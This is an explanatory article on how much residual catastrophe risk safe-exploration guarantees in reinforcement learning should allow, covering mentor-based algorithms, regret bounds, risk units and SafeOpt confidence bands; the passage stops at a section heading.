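# What level of residual catastrophe risk should safe-exploration guarantees aim for?

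## What is residual catastrophe risk, and why does a learning agent have any?

Residual catastrophe risk is the probability that a system will make an irreparable error even after its designers have taken all their safety measures. The subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents, such as programs or robots, that learn by acting. The agent chooses an action, observes the result, receives a number called a reward that scores how well things went, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. An agent that already knew its surroundings could avoid the fatal actions, but a learning agent starts without that knowledge and may have no way to get it except by acting.

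*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, meaning harm that no later good performance can make up for. Serious medical errors, wrecked robotic vehicles and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure all count. The harm can be any size, from a single fatal crash to human extinction.

### Exploration

Exploration means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Someone who moves to a new town and eats every night at the first decent restaurant she finds will avoid terrible dinners, but she will never discover the much better place around the corner. If she tries a few others, some meals will disappoint her, but years of better dinners will make up for them.

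Most learning algorithms accept early mistakes in exchange for later gains. Many follow a rule called optimism under uncertainty, which treats an untried option as promising until experience shows otherwise. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that this rule assumes the later gains can make up for the mistakes. That assumption holds when an agent is choosing restaurants, but not when a single trial can cause an irreversible catastrophe.

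As a child, one of the researchers on Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) had a theory that people might be able to fly if they jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. He was obviously right not to jump. Writing an algorithm that reliably makes the same decision is harder, and the paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proves that one ambitious class of agents cannot reliably make it.

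These agents are "asymptotically optimal": in any environment that a computer could simulate, they eventually act as well as anyone could from the position they have reached by then. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions nine times with no benefit. Its experience so far is consistent with an environment in which the tenth try brings maximum reward forever, so it has to make the tenth try, and the eleventh for the same reason. If one of these sequences has a small but fixed chance of destroying the agent, and the opportunity to try it keeps coming back, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. The only alternative is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean a drastic loss of ability in general (hence "incapacitated"). The theorem's one assumption about the real environment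 is that no course of action there yields near-maximal reward forever.

A less ambitious agent can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions: one always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if that date ever comes. At the start, testing the second action has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing it, so an agent that maximizes expected reward tests it. If a test at step 100 still gives nothing, the probability that the date will never come has reached 102/103, and another test is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent then stops testing, so it may be wrong forever and never find out. A learning agent's risk therefore depends partly on how much its designers require it to discover.

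### The Heaven or Hell problem

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the simplest form of this difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent can take either of two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes them.

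*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an earlier version that shows why a better algorithm does not help. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action *b* sends the agent to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is the same with *a* and *b* swapped. The two look identical before the first move, so any algorithm must choose *a* with the same probability *q* in both. It then falls into the trap with probability *q* in the second environment and at least 1 − *q* in the first, so in one of them the probability is at least one half. No learning algorithm can guarantee better odds than a coin toss, because the agent can only find out which action leads to the trap by trying one, and it cannot leave the trap if it chooses wrongly.

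Learning theorists measure this failure with regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects over a run than a reference policy would have. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, T, is the number of decisions in the run. Kosoy uses the best possible policy as the reference. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* uses a mentor, which is a trusted human or policy that the agent can ask what to do and that need not be perfect. If the mentor goes to Heaven (reward 1 per step) and the agent goes to Hell (reward 0), the agent's regret is T − 1. Over a million decisions, the agent loses 999,999 units of reward because of one choice.

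Real situations are rarely this symmetrical. A cliff, for example, looks different from safe ground. But it looks dangerous only to someone who brings knowledge from elsewhere. The problem illustrates that some information about danger has to come from a source other than trial.

### Four ways out

The most common way to avoid this problem is to assume that every error is recoverable. This property, called ergodicity, means that the agent can get from any situation to any other. A subtler version of this approach compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its current situation. An agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, then gets a perfect score. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to do well by such standards across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Assuming that errors are recoverable is fine for recommending films,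 but the assumption fails in the applications where people would most want a guarantee.

The second way to avoid the problem is through resets, where someone or something puts the agent back at the start after each attempt. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an Atari game, where an agent that loses just plays again, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may never get to learn from the mistake.

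In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured the effect of resets in simulation. In one test, a robot arm learned to reposition objects on a table, and they moved the target positions progressively closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. To check whether the task was just harder near the edge, they added a shelf just below the tabletop, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but no run ended with one permanently out of reach. The damage therefore came from irreversibility and had little to do with the difficulty of the task.

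In a navigation task from the same benchmark, where the corridor contained a trap, one method that plans ahead with a learned model eventually found a route past the trap with no losses. But it fell in while it was still exploring, so the learning process was unsafe even though the final policy was safe. Designers can have the agent learn in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, but a sufficiently general agent will later meet situations that the simulator left out.

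A third way to avoid residual risk is to give the agent prior knowledge. In the strong form, designers tell the agent exactly which actions are catastrophic, so it has nothing left to learn about danger. In a weaker form, they give it one action that is always safe. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that never exceeds 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in familiar conditions and that rewards change only gradually as conditions become less familiar, so it can start by acting in familiar conditions and gradually extend to less familiar ones. They also prove that if every situation lies far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee good performance, and the best course is to abstain every time. The approach also requires abstaining to be harmless. A diagnostic program can decline to give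 an opinion, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equivalent.

The fourth way out is to ask a mentor, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot or a backup driver in an autonomous car. The agent can then learn which action leads to Hell without taking it. Kosoy requires that the mentor never enter a trap and have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Cohen and colleagues have the agent leave all exploration to the mentor. Under assumptions like these, theorists have proved that an agent's performance can approach the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. But a guarantee of matching the mentor still allows for the mentor's own mistakes. If a surgeon makes a fatal error once in 10,000 operations, a robot that matches her perfectly does too.

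Each of these routes replaces some dangerous trials with an assumption, and residual risk is what remains when the assumption is slightly false or the learning is incomplete. For example, the list of forbidden actions may have a gap, or the agent may mistake a strange situation for a familiar one. We shouldn't expect the remaining probability to be exactly zero, so we have to decide how small it should be and in what units to measure it.

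### A risk figure needs a unit

If a developer says a system's residual risk is one in a million, that could mean per decision, per hour, per year, per deployment or per person. Depending on the unit, the risk could be negligible or disaster could be nearly certain.

Comparing risks stated in different units can be misleading. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the risk of death from various causes around the year 2000. It gives the risk as 1 in 320,000 per climb for rock climbing and 1 in 16,800 per year for road accidents. The climbing figure assumes an average of 20 climbs per climber per year, so the average climber's yearly risk is about 1 in 16,000. That is practically the same as the risk from roads, even though the per-climb figure is about nineteen times smaller.

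Aviation uses another unit, the flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. "Catastrophic" has a narrower meaning there: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Engineers normally divide the probability of the failure during a typical flight by the flight's length in hours, so the figure is an average and doesn't show that some parts of a flight are riskier than others.

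Converting between units takes one formula. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe at a single decision, given that none has happened yet. The agent gets through the first decision with probability 1 − *p*, through the first two with probability (1 − *p*)², and through all T with probability (1 − *p*)^T. The probability of at least one catastrophe during the run is therefore

**1 − (1 − *p*)^T**

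Plaut, Zhu and Russell explain that the decisions need not be independent, as long as each probability is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. When *p* × T is much smaller than 1, the formula gives almost exactly *p* × T, so the permitted risk per decision is roughly the permitted risk for the whole period divided by the number of decisions.

An agent that makes one decision a second all year makes about 31.5 million decisions. If its catastrophe risk is limited to one in a million per year, the limit per decision is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in roughly 30 trillion. The table expresses the same risk in several units.

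| Unit | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One decision (one per second) | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One hour | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One year | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One ten-year deployment | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One year, at least one catastrophe among a million independent copies | 0.63 |

The last row matters for software because software is easy to copy. If a million machines each operate at a limit that sounds strict for one, a catastrophe among them is probable every year. Copies that share a flaw may fail together, which makes a bad year less likely but much worse. The same arithmetic applies to the number of people exposed: if a system exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, we should expect one death a year.

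An agent that makes one decision a second, with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per decision, has a better than even chance of catastrophe after just over eight days.

A learning agent should become safer with experience, so *p* need not stay constant. Shaik and Venkataraman note that if the risk per decision stays above any fixed floor, the probability of surviving forever is zero. The agent has a chance of surviving forever only if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk at decision *t* is 1/*t*, starting from the second decision, the chance of surviving through decision *T* is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*T* − 1)/*T* = 1/*T*, which approaches zero. If the risk is 1/*t*² instead, the chance of survival approaches one half. Neither agent is safe enough to run a reactor, even though the risk per decision goes to zero in both cases.

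Learning theory and safety regulation both provide targets for this kind of risk. Learning theory offers guarantees that the chance of catastrophe shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, or stays below a probability the designer picks. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemicals set numerical limits for finite periods, or require operators to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

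## What is promised when the risk is said to vanish in the limit?

When learning theorists prove that the risk of catastrophe goes to zero in the limit, they usually compare runs of different lengths. They bound the risk for a run of T decisions, then show that the bound approaches zero as T increases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, gives the clearest result of this kind, for an agent whose only goal is to survive.

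At each decision in the model, the agent observes an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action and takes it. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that decision, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. For example, three decisions with payoffs of 0.99, 1 and 0.98 give a survival probability of about 0.97.

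The agent never observes these payoffs, just as a surgeon whose patient lives doesn't find out whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. The agent learns about danger only from the mentor.

An early version of the paper defines regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent survives with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02. The published version subtracts the logarithms of the products instead, which is stricter when the mentor is bad. If the mentor survives with probability 0.001 and the agent is certain to fail, the plain difference is 0.001, but the difference in logarithms is infinite. The two definitions give nearly the same result when the mentor is almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have such a mentor, and that perhaps nobody should build the application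 if none exists.

### Sublinear and subconstant regret

Learning theorists normally aim for sublinear regret, where the average regret per decision goes to zero but the total may keep growing. That is sensible for lost sales, but the total is what matters when regret means extra probability of death. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for subconstant regret, where the total itself must go to zero as T grows.

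Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds the same small risk at every decision. The table shows the probability of at least one catastrophe for three sizes of that risk.

| Extra risk per decision | Run of 10,000 decisions | Run of 1,000,000 decisions | Total regret (sum of the extra risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | almost 1 | almost 1 | grows, but sublinearly |
| 1/T | 0.63 | 0.63 | constant |
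| 1/T^1.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | subconstant |

In every row the risk per decision goes to zero as the run gets longer. In the top row it falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, so catastrophe remains practically certain. The risk over the whole run falls only in the bottom row.

### Why a perfect mentor is not enough

An agent that always asks has no regret, but it also has no independence. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the number of questions to be sublinear as well, so that the share of decisions on which the agent asks goes to zero. Their first theorem is that this is impossible in general. For any algorithm that asks sublinearly often, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows: there are environments in which the mentor survives for certain and the agent almost certainly doesn't. (With logarithms, the regret grows without bound.)

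The proof uses an environment with two actions, where the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The interval is split into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, where L is the fastest rate at which the payoff may change. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses are independent, and the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another.

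The remaining step is to choose f. If there are as many sections as decisions, each mistake adds so little risk that even an agent that is always wrong survives with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% when L is 1. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, roughly the square root of the product of T and the number of questions.

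For example, suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a run of a million decisions. There are then about 31,600 sections, and at least 30,600 of them contain no question. In those sections the agent can only guess, and it guesses wrongly about half the time. A wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 63,000 chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. But the agent makes about 484,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of survival is about 2%.

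The agent fails because the mentor's policy contains too much to learn. Every coin toss is a separate fact, and the number of tosses grows faster than the number of questions. A positive result therefore needs some limit on how complicated the mentor can be.

### What the agent has to know

Plaut and colleagues make two main assumptions. One, which they call local generalization, is that an action the mentor took for a similar input is nearly as safe now as what the mentor would do now. If *x* is the current input and *x*′ an earlier one, then

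**|payoff at *x* of the mentor's action for *x* − payoff at *x* of the mentor's action for *x*′| ≤ L × (distance between *x* and *x*′)**

If a doctor says it's safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. Some assumption like this is necessary because, without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal. The agent would then have to copy the mentor without a single mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for simple classes of policy.

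The assumption can fail if the measurements leave out something important. If the danger rises abruptly at 3 mm, the two spots aren't really similar, and a good encoding of the images would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or construct the encoding, but it must measure how far the current input is from earlier ones. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that such a measurement is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

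The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if catastrophe were impossible. Two conditions can make a class learnable in this sense:

- **Finite Littlestone dimension.** This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if the learner sees the right answer after every guess. When it is finite, the adversary may choose any inputs.
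- **Finite VC dimension, with smooth inputs.** The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. Smoothness means that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if inputs were uniformly random.

The rule "treat the patient if the temperature is above some cutoff" shows why there are two conditions. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff treats the cooler of two patients but not the warmer one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep picking temperatures in the range where the cutoff might still lie. If the inputs are smooth, the adversary can't choose temperatures so precisely, and the learner soon narrows that range enough that few patients fall inside it.

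### How the algorithm works

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a rule for asking about unfamiliar inputs. Its main setting, a small number ε, controls both parts.

1. Before the run, the algorithm replaces the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and gives each policy on the list the same weight.
2. At each decision, with probability 1/√(εT), the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. This is a version of a standard learning method called Hedge.
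3. If it doesn't ask, it draws a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and looks at the action which that policy proposes.
4. It then finds the nearest recorded input for which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is more than ε^(1/n) away, where n is the number of dimensions of the input, the agent asks the mentor and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

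Step 4 requires a precedent for the same action. If the learner proposes ignoring a spot, a spot that the doctor decided to remove does not count as a precedent, however similar the two spots are.

The safety proof multiplies a limit on the number of mistakes by a limit on the risk each one adds. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, meaning decisions on which the agent's action differs from the mentor's. The familiarity check limits the risk from each mistake by ensuring that the mentor took the agent's action for an input at most ε^(1/n) away. Local generalization then implies that the mistake adds at most L × ε^(1/n) to the risk. The agent can therefore make many mistakes and still be safe, as long as each adds little enough risk.

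Plaut and colleagues first state the result for any ε (Theorem 5.1). When there are two actions, the expected regret is at most of order

**(dL/σ) × T × ε^(1+1/n) × log(1/ε) × log T**

and the expected number of questions is at most of order

**√(T/ε) + (d/σ) × T × ε × log(1/ε) × log T + Dⁿ/ε**

The symbols mean the following:

- **T** is the number of decisions in the run.
- **n** is the number of dimensions of the input, such as the number of measurements that describe a patient.
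- **d** is the VC or Littlestone dimension of the class of policies.
- **L** is the constant from local generalization: a larger L means that safety changes faster between similar inputs.
- **σ** is the smoothness of the inputs, from 0 to 1. It drops out if the Littlestone dimension is finite.
- **D** is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the run.

"Of order" means the formulas leave out a constant factor, so they don't by themselves give a probability for any particular deployment. In the VC case, T must also be large enough for the chosen ε.

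Of the three terms in the number of questions, √(T/ε) comes from the random questions in step 2, the middle term comes from questions that follow a wrong proposal, and Dⁿ/ε is roughly the number of examples needed to have one near every possible input.

A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but requires more questions. If ε is T^(−a), the regret bound goes to zero only when *a* is greater than n/(n+1), and the number of questions is sublinear only when *a* is less than 1. So *a* must lie between 1/2 and 1 with one input dimension (n = 1), and between 0.91 and 1 with ten. Even at the upper end, where the agent asks at almost every decision, the bound on the risk falls only about as fast as T^(−1/n).

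### How fast the risk falls

Plaut and colleagues choose *a* = 2n/(2n+1), which lies inside that range for every n. This gives their main result (Theorem 5.2):

**regret of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T**

**questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)**

The exponent of T in the regret bound is negative, so the bound goes to zero as T grows. The exponent of T in the number of questions is less than 1, so the share of decisions on which the agent asks also goes to zero.

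In the 2026 journal version of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues give a more general proof that any ordinary learner that makes few enough mistakes can replace Hedge. The exponents are slightly different, so the bound on the risk falls a little more slowly, but the agent asks fewer questions.

| Input dimensions | Regret in *Avoiding Catastrophe* | Questions in *Avoiding Catastrophe* | Regret in *Irreversible Dynamics* | Questions in *Irreversible Dynamics* |
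|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(−1/4) | T^(3/4) |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(41/42) | T^(−1/22) | T^(21/22) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. With ten dimensions, the risk barely falls and the agent asks almost all the time, because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. Ten is not many for a description of a patient or a street. The exponents would probably improve if the agent started with a large set of examples from the mentor, as Plaut and colleagues suggest, since it would have less of the space to ask about.

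### When the agent also has a job to do

An agent that only has to survive can ignore everything else, but a useful one also has to earn reward, and its actions change the situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* covers this case. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and go their separate ways, and regret is the difference between their total expected rewards. Plaut and colleagues prove that the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe, without modification, has a reward regret of order

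**L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)**

The bound on reward regret is the catastrophe bound multiplied by T. In each state, the agent's action may lead to slightly different probabilities for what comes next than the mentor's action would. Adding up these differences bounds the probability that the agent has left the mentor's path. If that probability is at most R, the agent loses at most about R in expected reward per decision, or R × T over a run of T decisions. R shrinks as T grows, but R × T does not, so the bound on reward regret is only sublinear in T.

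Sublinear reward regret rules out some catastrophes. If the mentor earns a reward of 1 per decision and an agent has a fixed chance of falling into a trap early on, its regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, which contradicts the bound. But an agent loses little reward if the catastrophe comes late. An agent that performs perfectly for 999,000 decisions and then destroys itself loses only the last 1,000 units out of a million. If it always destroys itself with √T decisions left, its regret is sublinear even though catastrophe is certain. The bound also leaves out harm that the reward doesn't measure, such as harm to bystanders.

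The algorithm is safer than its reward bound alone suggests. The argument about leaving the mentor's path applies to any set of states, including the set in which the agent has been destroyed. If the agent can't leave that set, its probability of being destroyed by the end of the run exceeds the mentor's by at most R, which goes to zero. It matters which guarantee a designer relies on, because another algorithm with the same sublinear reward regret might not have this protection.

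This argument also fills a gap in the model where the agent only has to survive. That model compares the agent's action with the mentor's action in the same situation. If a self-driving car gets onto an icy road that the mentor would have avoided, and the mentor would be just as likely to crash there, the car has no regret on the ice. When the car's path is instead compared with the path the mentor would have taken, getting onto the icy road counts toward the car's regret.

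### A mentor who is safe but not very good

In the work described so far, the agent tries to match the mentor. Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, who only has to be safe and occasionally right. In an environment without traps, a mentor who acts at random would qualify. An agent that always deferred to such a mentor would be safe but might be nearly useless.

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, plans for a while as if it were true, then picks again. The agent takes an action only if the mentor has some chance of taking it in the same situation under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the mentor. An action that passes this check must be safe, provided that the true hypothesis is still on the list.

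The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, which creates the residual risk. If misleading observations cause it to discard the true hypothesis, it can confidently enter a trap. With N equally likely hypotheses at the start, the chance of this mistake is at most of order η × N. If the agent never discarded hypotheses, it might have to keep delegating because of one it had almost ruled out.

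Kosoy discounts future rewards instead of fixing the number of decisions. Each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1, so the agent effectively plans about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. As γ approaches 1, the regret averaged over this horizon falls as H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4), except with a small probability. That is far fewer requests for help than Plaut and colleagues' method needs, but Kosoy assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Her bound also worsens rapidly as the number of hypotheses increases, and a realistic list would be enormous.

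### No mentor at all

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can abstain but has no mentor, in a setting where a single loss can be arbitrarily large. They prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from familiar conditions infinite, then for some reward functions an agent that always acts on its first input has infinite expected regret from that action alone.

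Their own algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region of radius ln T around familiar conditions. It divides the region into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until it has enough evidence that acting there does harm. The regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), with logarithmic factors, plus T times the probability that an input falls outside the region. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this total is sublinear in T.

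This agent learns about danger by suffering some harm, and the harm it will accept grows with the horizon. The radius of the trusted region is about 14 for a million decisions and 21 for a billion, so the agent with the longer run ventures further and can suffer larger individual losses. That makes sense for losses that later gains can offset. A loss of 1,000 cancels everything an agent could earn in 1,000 decisions, but only 0.1% of what it could earn in a million. Liaw and Plaut point out that, for this reason, any error in their model can be made up for over a long enough run. A death doesn't become less serious over a longer run, so their guarantee is better suited to recoverable losses than to fatal mistakes.

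### Longer runs and older agents

"In the limit" can also refer to what happens as a single agent gets older. Cohen and colleagues use it this way in their theorem that asymptotically optimal agents eventually try everything and end up destroyed or incapacitated. For any other event within such an agent's power, either the event eventually happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that as Mentee ages, its probability of asking goes to zero and its performance at least matches the mentor's from the same position. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee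 asked on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. But Cohen and colleagues say there is no guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it might misjudge an unfamiliar danger while acting on its own beliefs.

In the results of Plaut and colleagues, each horizon has a different agent. The designer chooses T in advance, and the algorithm's settings depend on it. With one input dimension, the settings are:

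| Planned run | Decisions on which the agent asks at random | Greatest distance that counts as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion | 3.2% | 0.000001 |

The agent with the longer run asks at random less often, but it is much stricter about what counts as familiar. It is safer over its run because the designer made it more cautious from its first decision. Kosoy's agent has the same limitation because its settings depend on the discount.

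A single agent's total risk can't shrink over time. Plaut and colleagues note that if the mentor always chooses the safest action, the agent's regret can only stay the same or increase with each decision. Any risk the agent took in its first thousand decisions still counts toward the total after a million. If the agent's behavior doesn't depend on T, the total can approach zero only if it was zero from the start.

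Designers often don't know how long a system will run. Plaut and colleagues mention the standard remedy, the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm for some number of decisions, restarts it with settings for twice as many, and keeps doubling. The bounds for successive blocks shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite even if the run never ends, but the sum doesn't go to zero. Leaving out logarithms, it is about five times the bound for the first block if the inputs have one dimension, and about 31 times if they have ten. A designer can make the sum arbitrarily small by starting with a longer block, but the agent is then stricter and asks the mentor more questions at the beginning.

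## What is promised when the designer chooses the failure probability?

Some theorems let the designer choose a probability, δ (delta), and guarantee that the chance of any unsafe action during the whole run is at most δ. If she sets δ to 0.01, on average at least 99 runs in 100 should finish without an unsafe action. This bound applies to the run she actually plans. If she plans to run one robot for one year, she has little use for knowing how its risk would shrink if the run were a thousand times longer.

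A very small δ is easy to accommodate in the formulas, but the assumptions they depend on are much harder to satisfy.

### SafeOpt

The best-known algorithm with such a guarantee is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Engineers use it to tune machines by trial, and its applications include robots and deep brain stimulation. Suppose an engineer wants better settings for a drone's flight controller. Every setting has a true score, a score below some threshold is unsafe, and each test flight gives a slightly noisy measurement of the score. SafeOpt then works as follows:

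1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that she knows to be safe. She also supplies L, the fastest rate at which the score can change from one setting to another.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score of every setting from the measurements so far. It gives each estimate a standard deviation, which is small near settings that the drone has already flown with and large far away from them.
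3. The algorithm draws an error band around the estimates, extending a certain number of standard deviations to each side.
4. It adds a setting to the safe set if the lower edge of the band at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two settings, is still above the threshold.
5. Within the safe set, it looks at settings that might have the best score and settings that might reveal more safe ones. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, then returns to step 2.

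Suppose the threshold is 0, the lower edge of the band at a safe setting is 3, and L is 10 per unit of distance. Every setting within 0.3 units is then also safe. A flight near the edge of that region may raise the lower edge of the band there, which lets the algorithm explore a little further. SafeOpt never jumps across an unsafe region, so it may miss the best setting if it can't get there safely.

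If the band contains the true score of every setting after every flight, SafeOpt can't try an unsafe setting. So the proof only has to show that the band is wide enough that the probability of it ever missing a true score is at most δ.

### The price of a smaller δ

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version of the band that an engineer can compute. It extends this far on each side of the estimate:

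**(B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(1/δ) + G)) × standard deviation**

The symbols mean the following:

- **B** is an upper limit on the "norm" of the true score function, which is a mathematical measure of how large and how wiggly the function is.
- **R** is a limit on the size of the measurement noise.
- **λ** is the noise variance that the engineer enters into the model.
- **G** starts at zero and grows as the measurements accumulate.

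The designer's choice of δ enters only through 2 ln(1/δ). Before any measurements, when G is zero, the square root has these values:

| δ | √(2 ln(1/δ)) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 |

Suppose B is 10, as in most of Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, and R/√λ is 1. Making the permitted failure probability δ 50 million times smaller, from 0.05 to one in a billion, then widens the band by only about a third, from 12.4 to 16.4 standard deviations. The relative increase is even smaller once G has grown.

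Reducing δ has such a small downside because δ covers only measurement noise. The true score function is fixed, and the probability in the theorem is the chance that noise makes the model wrong about it. It doesn't include the chance that the engineer chose B, L or R wrongly. If B is too small, the band may be too narrow whatever value of δ she enters.

### What engineers use instead

The proven bands are often so wide that the algorithm can hardly explore. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the formula for the bands' width with a guess. Common choices extend the band 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations to each side, however many measurements there are. This voids the guarantee because δ is no longer part of the calculation.

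Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tested one of these implementations on a real drone. Their paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extends SafeOpt to handle safety limits that are separate from the performance score, and proves that the extended version is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. For the experiments they used a band of 2 standard deviations. The drone had to move one meter and settle, and the range of possible settings deliberately included some that would certainly crash it. In 30 test flights, the algorithm never tried a setting below the safety threshold. In another test, with a different controller, an optimizer without the safety limit eventually tried an unsafe setting.

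Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a band of constant width roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not across all trials. With normally distributed errors, the true score lies more than 2 standard deviations below the estimate about 2.3% of the time. If every flight carried that much risk, the chance of at least one failure in 30 flights would be about 50%. The real risk was probably much lower, since many flights used settings well inside the safe region, but the method doesn't provide an estimate of how much lower.

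Fiedler and colleagues tested the guess in simulation. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. On average, a band of 2 standard deviations failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

A band can fail somewhere without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran the algorithm itself. For each function, they set a threshold that made part of its range unsafe, then ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times. They set δ to 0.01 in the versions that used it.

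| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed band of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven band, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven band, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven band, B = 20 (too large) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
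| LoSBO (described below) | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the score of the setting that the algorithm estimates to be best, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the highest possible score is 100%.

The average in the second row is misleading. When B was too small, 0.859% of runs overall included an unsafe trial, which is within the δ of 1%, but for one function the rate was 13 times that limit. The theorem is supposed to hold for every function that meets its assumptions. An engineer with only one drone to tune doesn't know in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

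With the correct B, a million runs produced no unsafe trials, so the true risk was far below the permitted 1%. But almost a third of the runs couldn't begin exploring. Doubling B as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds.

### Assumptions that an engineer can check

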